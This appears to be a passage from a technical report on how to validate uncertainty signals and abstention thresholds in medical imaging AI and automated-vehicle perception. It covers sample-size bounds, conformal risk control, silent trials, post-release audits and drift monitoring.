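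A few errors do not rule out a pass, but they raise the number of cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the exact binomial bound. If the system makes k errors on n accepted cases, the upper limit b on its true error rate solves

Σ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k.

In other words, b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance. Setting b to 0.1% gives the number of cases needed:

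| Errors allowed | Accepted cases | All cases at 70% coverage | Chance of passing if the true risk is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 4,280 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 6,770 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 8,990 | 39% |

The last column shows that a system twice as good as required will usually fail these tests. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs either a much better system or a much larger test.

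The hospital must also choose the row before it starts. Suppose it plans to allow no errors, sees one, extends the test to 4,742 cases, sees another and extends it to 6,294. A system with a true risk of 0.1% then has three chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 9%.

The calculation assumes that cases are independent, but photographs of a patient's two eyes are not. If errors in the two eyes have a correlation of 0.5, the hospital needs roughly 4,500 photographs instead of 2,995. The calculation also assumes that the reference answers are right. If the experts who supply them are wrong on 0.5% of cases, a perfect system would appear to make about 15 errors. Someone would have to review each disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the software.

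### 149 cancers without a miss

Selective risk is a poor measure of safety when a disease is rare. If six in 1,000 women have cancer, a program that clears everybody is wrong only 0.6% of the time. A screening service therefore needs a separate limit on the miss rate, the share of women with cancer whom the program clears by itself.

With a limit of 2%, the same formula gives 149 cancers with none missed, or about 25,000 women screened. If the program misses one cancer, the service needs 236 cancers, or about 39,000 women. If it misses two, the service needs 313 cancers, or about 52,000 women. Cancers that the program refers count as caught here, although the radiologist may still miss them. If the service measures the miss rate only among cancers that the program decides itself, and the program refers half of all cancers, the service must screen twice as many women.

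Germany's PRAIM study was large enough for a limit like this. The software tagged 20 of the roughly 1,700 cancers found in the AI group as normal, which gives an upper limit of about 1.7%. But that total leaves out cancers that radiologists also missed, so a full count isn't possible until the interval cancers are known.

### Seven combinations of three inputs

A system that can use an X-ray, blood tests and clinical notes may receive any one, any two, or all three of them, which makes 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations. Showing that the selective risk is below 0.1% takes 2,995 accepted cases without an error for each combination, so all seven take 7 × 2,995 = 20,965. If the hospital also wants separate evidence for each of four age groups, it needs 28 sets of cases, or 83,860 cases in total.

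Even these totals assume that every combination is equally common. If only 2% of accepted cases have notes but no X-ray or blood tests, the hospital needs about 150,000 accepted cases to collect 2,995 of them. Testing each of the seven combinations separately at 95% confidence also leaves less than 95% confidence that all seven limits hold. To reach 95% for all seven together, the hospital can divide the 5% chance of a false pass by seven, which raises the requirement to 4,940 cases per combination.

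Few hospitals could collect that much data. They could accept a looser limit for rare combinations, since showing a risk below 1% takes only 299 cases, or make the system abstain whenever there is too little evidence for a combination. Abstaining is usually better in a clinic, because a rare combination adds few referrals. A car that loses its lidar has no such easy alternative, so its maker needs evidence that the car can drive to a safe stop with its remaining sensors.

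### Choosing the threshold on the test data

All these figures assume that the developer fixed the threshold before seeing the test results. Suppose a system accepts 4,000 test cases at a threshold of 0.913 and makes one error, on a case with a confidence of exactly 0.913. The upper limit on its risk is 0.119%. The developer raises the threshold to 0.914, which removes that case and nine others. The system now has no errors in 3,990 cases, and the formula gives an upper limit of 0.075%. The true risk has hardly changed, but the system now appears to meet the 0.1% limit.

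Comparing several signals on the same cases causes the same problem. If ten abstention rules each have a true risk of 0.1% and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. If the rules accept mostly the same cases, the chance is smaller but still usually above 5%.

The simplest correction is to choose the signal and threshold on a calibration set, then test them once on separate cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv's "selection with guaranteed risk" uses one set for both steps. The method sorts m labelled cases by confidence and searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range, so it tries only log₂ m thresholds, rounded up. It divides the permitted chance of a false assurance among them. With 8,000 cases it tries 13 thresholds, and an error-free result needs 5,558 accepted cases instead of the 2,995 needed for a single threshold. Using a separate test set takes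 about as many accepted cases in total if the developer needs some 2,500 to choose the threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of about 5,000 new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The error rate on new images was below the target in all six settings. However, their reported guarantees look too strong. For the 1% target, they give an upper bound of 0.99% at 99.9% confidence, but their own formula should give a bound of about 1.5% for about 31 errors on 3,900 accepted calibration images. A developer who uses the method should recompute the bound independently.

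Without calibration, a rule can also miss its accuracy target. Zitnik Lab tested rules for selecting glioma patients likely to survive at least 18 months, aiming for 95% of selections to be correct. A simple threshold on the model's output was right for 77.7% of the patients it selected, while StratCP, which uses labelled calibration cases, was right for 95.4%.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the conformal method described earlier to other kinds of loss, including the miss rate, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains. The developer chooses a maximum average loss α and a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. The method picks the smallest λ for which

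n/(n + 1) × (average loss on n calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss on one case. To control missed cancers, the calibration cases are women with cancer, and the loss is 1 if the program clears the woman and 0 otherwise. If the program misses none of them, the condition for a 2% limit becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.02, so 49 cancers are enough.

These 49 cancers are a third of the 149 needed before, because the guarantee is weaker. Like the coverage guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, it holds only on average, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. If many hospitals calibrated their programs this way, the average miss rate would be at most 2%, but some hospitals could have a higher rate. For a program with a fixed threshold, 49 cancers without a miss show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 5.9%. A regulator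 deciding on one product needs the stronger guarantee.

The method also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any case. A loss that counts missed cancers meets this condition, because a stricter setting only turns answers into referrals. Selective risk does not meet it, because it can rise if the system is wrong more often on its most confident cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition, the average loss can exceed the target by an arbitrary amount.

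*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to replace each case's loss with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system abstain far more than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead relies on stability, which roughly means that one extra case should have little effect on the chosen setting. A simpler option is to limit wrong answers as a share of all cases, including abstentions, because that share cannot rise as the system answers less. At 70% coverage, a limit of 0.07% of all cases corresponds to a selective risk of 0.1%.

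### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation applied the zero-error formula to road deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the human one,

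n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. Showing that automated cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. At Waymo's pace of about four million miles a week in early 2026, these distances would take 16 months and 53 years.

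Waymo has now driven almost the shorter distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 by its own count. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of those miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo acknowledges that this is not enough driving for a statistically significant result on deaths.

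The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of about 82%. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a reduction in injuries of only 20%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. But in Waymo's own analysis of injury crashes, San Francisco had the largest reduction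 of the five areas, at 90%. The two studies cover different miles and appear to count different crashes, but a company that cites one city's safety record should be able to explain such a gap.

### Why the fleet record does not test the monitor

A low crash rate reflects the combined effect of the driving software, the uncertainty monitor, the remote agents and other drivers who brake in time, so it does not show how much the monitor contributes. Suppose one company's cars make one dangerous error per million miles and its monitor catches none. Another company's cars make ten, and its monitor catches nine. Both fleets have one uncaught error per million miles and could have the same crash rate.

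To measure how reliably a monitor catches dangerous errors, a company has to count errors rather than miles. Showing that a monitor catches more than 90% of them takes 29 errors, all caught. Showing that it catches more than 98% takes 149, again all caught. At one error per million miles, collecting 149 errors means driving 149 million miles, and the company must also find the errors that caused neither an alarm nor a crash. People would need to review a random sample of uneventful drives, because reviewing only the drives with alarms would make almost any monitor look good.

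A crash record can also leave out serious failures. The recent closed-lane incidents would not appear in one because, by Waymo's account, none involved a crash. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where the incidents took place. It includes drives on which a remote agent helped, so it cannot show how the cars would have performed without that help.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo says it combines releases because splitting the data would reduce statistical power, and that recent miles make up a growing share. It assesses each new release separately before use. This is a good defense of using the combined data to judge whether the fleet has been safer than human drivers so far, but a weaker one for judging the monitor, because a software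 update can suddenly change an alarm threshold without changing the fleet's past record.

Adding up miles also requires assumptions about how failures occur. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* lists the assumptions of the usual Poisson model: events are independent, they do not happen simultaneously, and their expected number is proportional to the distance driven. The San Francisco power cut violated the first two because it stopped many cars at once, and a million miles without incident beforehand would have provided little evidence about that risk.

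### Getting by with less data

Developers can test fewer cases by deliberately choosing hard ones. A hospital that needs 149 cancers can take them from its archive instead of screening 25,000 women. This works if the archived cancers resemble those the program will be used on. They may not, because archives contain only cancers that somebody eventually found, and old scanners may have produced different images. The hospital still needs ordinary cases to measure false alarms and coverage.

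Hard cases can also reduce the 2,995 needed for selective risk. Suppose 10% of accepted cases are hard, and the developer assumes that the risk on the other 90% is at most 0.01%. Overall risk stays below 0.1% if the risk on hard cases is below

(0.1% − 0.9 × 0.01%) / 0.1 = 0.91%,

and showing that takes only 328 hard cases without an error. But the saving depends on the assumption about easy cases, and testing it directly would take nearly 30,000 of them. Confident errors on familiar-looking inputs would be in this untested group. A safer compromise is to test many hard cases and a random sample of easy ones, then weight each group by its real frequency. If the hard cases turn out to make up 20% of real cases instead of 10%, the estimate will be too low.

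Simulation lets a car company create thousands of dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Waymo reports a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but a collection of human crashes will not include failures specific to robotaxis, such as waiting at a dark traffic light for a remote answer.

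Uncertainty monitors are especially hard to test in simulation. An out-of-distribution check may raise an alarm because an image is computer-generated rather than because the scene is dangerous, which would exaggerate its catch rate. Simulated fog may also be simpler than real fog, which would make the test too easy. A company can check for these problems by recreating several hundred real drives in the simulator and comparing the alarms from each drive with those from its simulated copy, though agreement on ordinary scenes may not extend to rare ones.

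In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt reviewed ways to reduce road testing. They found serious shortcomings in all of them, and none could fully replace tests on real roads. They also note that a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much real-world test driving for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems, although the usual calculation would require an infeasible distance at higher levels of automation. A manufacturer that follows this suggestion will have to supply the remaining evidence through simulation, staged tests and monitoring after release, and justify the assumptions behind each.

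## Which tests should a multimodal uncertainty signal pass before use?

An uncertainty signal should pass seven tests before a hospital or a car company relies on it. No single standard sets out the whole sequence. Some tests come from standards, draft guidance or published studies, and others are inferred from the failures described so far. The cheaper tests, which use stored data, come first so that a signal that fails them never reaches a patient or a road.

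| Step | The signal passes if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write the claim | It has fixed limits to meet | Standards for identifying hazards, inference for the choice of limits |
| Test at outside sites | Each important group and condition stays within the limits | Draft regulatory guidance and a published study |
| Alter the inputs | It rises when a case loses the input that decides it | Published studies in medicine, inference for cars |
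| Look for shared failures | It catches the predictor's real errors | Published studies |
| Run a silent trial | It still works on live cases | Published studies |
| Test the recipients | People handle the referred cases safely, even in a surge | Draft regulatory guidance for normal use, inference for surges |
| Release in stages | Audits confirm the limits at each stage | Published guidance for the stages, inference for the audits |

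### Writing the claim

Two examples run through the sequence. One is a hospital system that reads chest X-rays together with clinical notes and laboratory results. The other is a pedestrian detector that combines camera, lidar and radar. Standards such as ISO 14971 and UL 4600 already expect manufacturers to identify hazards and justify the remaining risk. For an abstaining system, the claim also needs three limits, shown here with invented figures:

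| | Chest X-ray system | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with pneumonia goes untreated | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Highest selective risk | 2% of the answers it gives | One missed pedestrian per 100,000 passed without an alarm |
| Lowest useful coverage | 60% of patients | 99% of driving time |
| Longest wait | One hour for a doctor's decision | 0.3 seconds before the car starts to slow |

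These limits determine how good the signal has to be. Suppose the X-ray system would be wrong on 80 of 1,000 patients if it answered every case. At 60% coverage it answers 600, and a 2% limit allows 12 errors among them. The 400 patients it refers must therefore include at least 68 of the 80 it would get wrong, or 85%. Referring 400 patients at random would catch only 40% on average.

The claim should also define an error in terms of harm. A detector that runs ten times a second can miss a person in one image and find them in the next without endangering them, so the car company should count a pedestrian as missed only if the detector fails for so long that the car can no longer brake in time. The hospital also needs a separate limit on missed cases, as in cancer screening.

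### Outside sites, conditions and subgroups

The developer then fixes the threshold and tests it on data from elsewhere. The FDA's draft guidance says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends keeping the test data away from the developers. By analogy, the car company should test in cities where it collected no training data.

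A signal should be tested at each level of image damage as well as overall, because a good overall result can hide poor performance at one level. Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, tested a monitor for software that outlines surgical instruments in video. They damaged the images at five levels of severity and set a single threshold intended to miss 10% of the software's failures. The monitor missed 10.0% overall, but 50.5% at the mildest level. The overall rate was much lower because many of the failures were on badly damaged images, where they were easier to catch.

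Setting a separate threshold for each level of damage brought every miss rate close to 10%, but it raised false alarms at the mildest level from 12.8% to 58.7%. The researchers knew how severe the damage was because they had added it themselves, whereas a hospital would have to estimate the severity before choosing a threshold.

A large number of images can make a test look larger than it is. Pham and colleagues had 825 undamaged test frames from only three operations. When they accounted for this, the 95% interval for one of the monitor's AUROC scores ran from 0.48, no better than chance, to 0.99, almost perfect. The hospital should therefore count patients and the car company separate drives.

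### Removing, corrupting, swapping and contradicting inputs

In the next test, the developer changes one input at a time and records whether the answer became wrong and whether the uncertainty signal rose. The signal does not have to rise every time, but it should rise when the case loses an input that a competent person would need to answer. For suspected pneumonia this is often the X-ray, and for heart failure it may be a blood test.

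| Change | Chest X-ray system | Pedestrian detector | When the signal should rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Delete the X-ray | Switch off the lidar | The other inputs cannot settle the answer |
| Corrupt | Blur the X-ray or scramble the blood results | Put dirt on the camera lens | The damage hides the finding or the person |
| Swap | Use another patient's X-ray | Use lidar data from a different moment | The new input conflicts with the rest |
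| Contradict | Edit the notes to deny what the X-ray shows | Erase the person from the lidar data only | Always, if the conflict affects the decision |

A model's confidence should fall when an input is missing or irrelevant, but some medical models fail even this simple test. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by replacing mammograms with unrelated photographs or blank images, or removing them altogether. The models' stated confidence did not fall, and MedGemma's rose from 57 to 95 out of 100 when the image was blank or absent. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) points out that a person cannot tell such an answer from one based on complete information. A useful signal would also identify the missing input, so that the clinic knows what to replace.

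Declining to answer from a blank image is not enough to pass, because a model may also decline when given the real image. In the mammography study, Qwen2-VL chose "none of the above" for 63% of one set of questions even with the real image. Nam and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of such answers on real images from the rate on blank, unrelated or missing ones, so that a model that refuses everything scores zero.

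Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's is a better test of whether a model uses the image than replacing the X-ray with noise or an unrelated picture. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. When shown random noise or a photograph of a cat, three of the models either declined questions about a finding or answered "no". This revealed their default answer but not how they used real X-rays, so the researchers also swapped in X-rays from patients with the opposite label for the finding in question. Four systems changed only about half of their correct answers, when they should have changed far more. One medical model, LLaVA-Med, answered "yes" whatever the image showed.

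The same study used a black rectangle to hide the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, then changed 30% of its correct answers, compared with 3% when a rectangle of the same size covered a corner instead. The corner test is needed because any black rectangle might change a model's answers.

Confidence did not indicate which answers depended on the marked area. Gemma 4's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the area was hidden and 99.7% for those that did not. This may not be a fault, because other parts of the image may have made the questions with unchanged answers easier. Hiding the area changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of another's, so even experts differ on how much one region matters. The systems' wrong answers had an average confidence of 81% to 98%, which is stronger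 evidence against using confidence.

A signal can respond correctly to missing inputs but not to corrupted ones. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, built a system that detects an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and laboratory results. Each input m contributes a precision τ_m, which is higher when its evidence is more definite, and a learned reliability weight r_m between 0 and 1. The uncertainty in each part of the combined representation is

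V = 1 / (1 + Σ r_m τ_m).

If the three weighted precisions are 4, 2 and 3, V is 1/10. If the X-ray is missing, its 4 drops out of the sum and V rises to 1/6. A missing input can therefore never lower V. But a corrupted input stays in the sum, and V rises only if the network lowers that input's weight or precision.

Palo and colleagues tested this with types of corruption they had not used in training. Scrambled laboratory results got less weight, and damaged X-rays got about the same weight as before. Badly damaged ECGs got more weight even though the system's performance dropped, which is a clear failure. The X-ray result is easier to excuse because many of the corruptions did little harm. Across all of them, the average AUROC was 0.759, compared with 0.758 for intact inputs.

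People should decide in advance which altered cases call for abstention. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) replaced one, two or all three inputs in cases that combined visual content, sound and text. Human annotators judged that a system should abstain on about 98% of cases with all three replaced, but on no more than 4% with two replaced, because the remaining input was usually enough. The decision should also depend on the possible harm. If only the lidar shows a person in the road, the car should slow down even though two other sensors disagree.

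The tests for the pedestrian detector are inferred from this medical work. Engineers can take a recording of a real pedestrian and delete the lidar points that hit the person while leaving the camera image unchanged. This takes little work, but editing may leave traces that make the altered cases easy to recognise. The company should therefore repeat some tests on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian, a dirty lidar cover and artificial rain. It should also degrade two sensors at once, since rain and dirt rarely affect only one.

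### Does the signal fail together with the predictor?

A monitor only adds safety if it reacts when the predictor is wrong. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and its monitor fails to react to 5% of dangerous scenes in a general test. If the two failed independently, they would both miss the same pedestrian in one case out of 20,000. But if both depend on a camera facing a low sun, the monitor might fail on 60% of the detector's actual misses, and the rate would rise to about one in 1,700. Developers should therefore collect the detector's real misses and test the monitor on those.

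A monitor may score well on altered inputs by detecting damaged images rather than wrong answers. To check for this, Pham and colleagues used only damaged images and tested whether their monitor could separate correct instrument outlines from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.594 for entropy. The test still mixed light and heavy damage, so part of the score could come from recognising heavy damage. Within a single level of severity, the monitor's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, which is good but less impressive.

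A more complicated monitor may add nothing to a simple one. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared monitors for LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans a car's path. Some monitors used the model's internal features. Others used only its output and, for VAD, basic information about the car's motion.

| | Internal features | Outputs and basic information |
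|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet, AUROC for lane errors | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| VAD, AUROC for path errors | 0.868 | 0.924 |

Adding the internal features to the simpler monitors did not clearly improve them. Advani and colleagues recommend running this comparison before claiming that access to a model's internals helps. The simpler monitor still left many errors. When it rejected the 20% of LaneSegNet frames with the highest risk, 33% of the remaining frames had an average lane error above half a metre. Rejecting 40% reduced this to 23%.

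All of these monitors also depend on the same sensors as the model. If the cameras never captured a person, a monitor can't find any sign of that person in the model's internal features or output. A check based on lidar alone would fail less often in low sun, although thick fog could still cause both the lidar check and the camera-based monitors to fail.

The hospital can look for shared failures by sorting the X-ray system's errors by cause, such as a portable scanner, a medical device in the image or an outdated blood result. If the signal catches 90% of errors overall but almost none of those caused by outdated blood results, a stricter threshold will probably not help. It would be better to use ordinary software to check the date of each result.

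### A silent trial

Tests on stored data miss many of the problems that can arise between the scanner and the software. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes silent evaluation as testing a system in its intended setting without affecting patient care. The system runs on live cases, but the people treating the patients do not see its output.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model classed every kidney as needing surgery.

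The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The new patients were also younger, but adjusting for age and for the side of the affected kidney barely helped.

Kwong and colleagues tested a predictor rather than an uncertainty signal, but a threshold on the model's own probability would also have failed. The model classed every kidney as needing surgery, so it was right only about those that did, and its probability could not be used to tell these from the others. The model had passed its test on stored data, and the problem appeared only in live cases.

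Hospitals have since run silent trials in other fields. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes six months of hidden predictions for 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital. It groups the results by month, which can reveal a gradual decline. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used a silent period in the UK's National Health Service to choose a system's settings and prepare its safety case.

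Researchers still have no agreed method for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports large differences in how they run these trials and measure success. A group called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader told mivision, an Australian eye-care magazine, that such trials should become mandatory.

For the X-ray system, the trial should record selective risk, coverage and the number of referrals in the busiest hour. The hospital can compare the hidden answers with each patient's final diagnosis, and a panel can settle the unclear cases. The pedestrian detector can run silently in cars with human drivers. The company should especially review moments when the driver braked for a person but the system neither detected the person nor raised an alarm. Drivers miss pedestrians too, so the company also needs to review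 some moments when the driver didn't brake.

### Testing the people who receive the cases

A silent trial cannot show how people respond to an abstention, because users never see it. The missed treatments in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues would not have appeared in such a trial. The FDA's draft guidance covers tests with users in normal conditions, but the recommendation to test with users during a surge is an inference, based mainly on the San Francisco power cut.

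The hospital can mix referred cases with known answers into doctors' ordinary work, showing each with the exact message the system will display. It should measure how often doctors are wrong, how long each decision takes and how many treatments they miss, then repeat the test with far more referrals. If doctors are wrong on 10% of referred cases in a normal week but 16% in a surge, a threshold set for normal conditions will, during a surge, refer some patients whom the system would have diagnosed more accurately than the doctors.

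A hospital can calculate what size of surge to test. Suppose a doctor can review 10 referrals an hour and normally receives 6, but a faulty scanner raises the number of referrals to 12 an hour for four hours. The backlog grows to 8 patients, and the last of them waits about 48 minutes, within the one-hour limit. At 14 referrals an hour, the backlog reaches 16 and the wait is about 96 minutes, so the hospital needs a second doctor on call or a way to pause the system.

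A moving car's first response to an alarm has to be automatic, because no person can answer within 0.3 seconds. Track tests should show that the car starts to slow in time and does not cause a crash behind it. The company should then have many simulated cars request help at once and measure the slowest response times as well as the average. Testers should deliberately give some wrong answers to see whether the car moves off anyway, as one did in Austin.

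### Releasing the system in stages

Guidance on medical AI already describes a staged approach. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* places bias checks in the silent stage. Before the next stage, researchers must also document stress tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants.

The hospital could start in one ward, with a doctor still reading every X-ray before anyone acts on the system's answer. If the results stay within the limits, it could drop the doctor's reading for one kind of answer, such as "no pneumonia" in adults under 60. The pedestrian detector could start in daylight at low speed with a trained driver on board. For each stage, the hospital or company should decide in advance which results will allow it to move on and which will require it to go back a stage. Otherwise, people under pressure to expand may explain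 away a bad result.

### Why errors among accepted cases go unseen

After release, the most dangerous errors are also the hardest to count, because they occur in cases the system handles itself. A person reviews every referred case, so the hospital soon learns how often the system would have been wrong on those. If nobody reviews the other cases, the hospital learns of a mistake only if the patient returns, complains or gets another test.

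Suppose the X-ray system answers 7,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, or 140. If only one error in ten is discovered, the hospital sees 14 and believes the error rate is 0.2%. If the signal then deteriorates and the errors double to 280, the hospital sees 28. The apparent rate is then 0.4%, still far below the 2% limit, while the true rate is 4%.

Random audits correct this. For example, the hospital has a doctor read 500 randomly chosen accepted cases again without seeing the system's answers. The doctor should find about 10 errors if the system's true error rate is 2% and about 20 if it is 4%. If the hospital investigates whenever an audit finds 16 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm in about one audit in 20 when the rate is 2%, and will detect a doubling to 4% about 85% of the time.

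The sample must include confident answers, because an audit of only the cases closest to the threshold would miss the confident errors that the signal is worst at catching. The hospital can still review more borderline cases if it then weights the results by how common each type of case is.

To do an audit, the car company saves recordings of randomly chosen stretches of driving with no alarm. Reviewers then look for pedestrians the detector missed. Unlike the car, they can see what happened next, so a person hidden at one moment may be obvious two seconds later. Recordings triggered only by hard braking would miss pedestrians who stepped back in time.

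Alarms need independent labels too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an alarm is not false just because someone intervened and prevented the failure. If a car slows for a person after an alarm and there is no collision, a company that counts only collisions would record a false alarm. It might then raise the alarm threshold and make the monitor worse.

### Drift and CUBICS

Conditions change after release. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a model trained on daytime images may start running at night, or software that expects temperatures in Celsius may receive them in Fahrenheit. A hospital or car company can often detect such changes without knowing the right answers, by tracking image brightness, missing blood results or the share of cases referred.

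These measures are less useful when the meaning of an input changes. Some heart drugs raise the blood marker BNP without making heart failure worse. If doctors start prescribing them widely, each BNP result may still look ordinary, but a high value will be weaker evidence of heart failure. An audit can detect the resulting errors because it checks the answers themselves.

An average can also hide a problem in one set of conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a method that divides driving into situations, such as rain at night, and updates a separate estimate for each. With r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated success rate under their standard settings is

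(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A situation without data therefore starts at 50%, and each new case has less effect as the evidence grows. If the car is uncertain about its situation, the method divides the evidence between the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% probability of fog and 20% of clear air, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for fog and 0.2 to that for clear air.

Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on an object detector and a large set of driving images. The detector found 65% of 24,650 labelled people, both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The formula estimates the detection rate in those foggy conditions at 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 44%. The overall figure doesn't show how poorly the detector performed in those conditions or how little data there was.

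The study estimated how well a detector works but didn't test whether an uncertainty signal catches its errors. A company could adapt the method to test the signal by auditing accepted cases and counting each correct one as a success and each wrong one as a failure. If the estimated success rate for fog at dawn is too low or too uncertain, the car could slow down or stay parked in those conditions until the company has more evidence.

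CUBICS gives old and new evidence equal weight, so it can react slowly to drift. Suppose a detector finds all of 1,000 pedestrians in one situation, and then its camera deteriorates and it misses 20 of the next 100. The formula still gives a success rate of 98%, although the recent rate is 80%. A car company should give recent cases more weight, which Herd and colleagues leave to future work. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Five conditions with four possible values each make 1,024 situations, most of which will have little data.

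### Retesting after a model update

An update can damage a signal even if it improves the predictor. Suppose the old X-ray model made 80 errors per 1,000 patients and the signal flagged 68, leaving 12 without a warning. The new model makes 40 errors, but they are harder to detect and the signal flags only 20. That leaves 20 errors without a warning, which exceeds the 2% limit at the same coverage.

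Pham and colleagues found that the best signal can depend on the model. On undamaged video, their monitor had an AUROC of 0.793 for the network it was built for, compared with 0.483 for entropy. On SAM2, a general model for outlining objects, the same monitor scored 0.930, but entropy scored 0.988 and a monitor trained on SAM2's own errors scored 0.997. A developer who kept the original monitor because it had beaten entropy on the first network would have chosen the worst of the three signals.

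After an update, the developer should set the threshold again and repeat the tests on data from outside sites, on altered inputs and for shared failures. Because these tests use stored data, much of the work can be automated. A shorter silent trial can then check the new software on live cases. If the update changes how many referrals people receive, which cases they receive or what the message says, the developer should also repeat the test with those people. It is unclear how often hospitals do any of this. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how they monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

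### Can a list of corruptions cover real novelty?

Tests with altered inputs cover only the changes that somebody thought of. A signal might catch blur, noise and missing sensors but fail on a problem that nobody thought to test. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that testing more changes does not solve this, because most faults in a model do not correspond to an obvious kind of input. The inputs that trigger these faults are especially hard to find when they look ordinary, fall within the operational design domain (ODD) and resemble the training data.

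Developers can partly test how a monitor handles unfamiliar input by leaving one kind of video damage out of its training. Pham and colleagues trained their monitor on five kinds and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each kind. The AUROC was 0.814, almost the same as the 0.827 from training on all six. When they trained only on undamaged video, it was 0.753. This is good evidence that the monitor had not simply memorised particular kinds of damage. But all six were computer-generated changes to image quality, such as blur and low contrast, so the result is little evidence of how the monitor would respond to an instrument that the software has never encountered.

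Independent monitors can catch some unforeseen problems because they apply a rule instead of comparing an input with known examples. A lidar check for solid obstacles, like the one Bansal and colleagues designed, can stop a car before it hits an overturned trailer, even if the developers never imagined one. In a hospital, ordinary software can check that the X-ray, notes and blood results belong to the same patient and date from the same illness. But each rule covers only one kind of mistake, and matching records can still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

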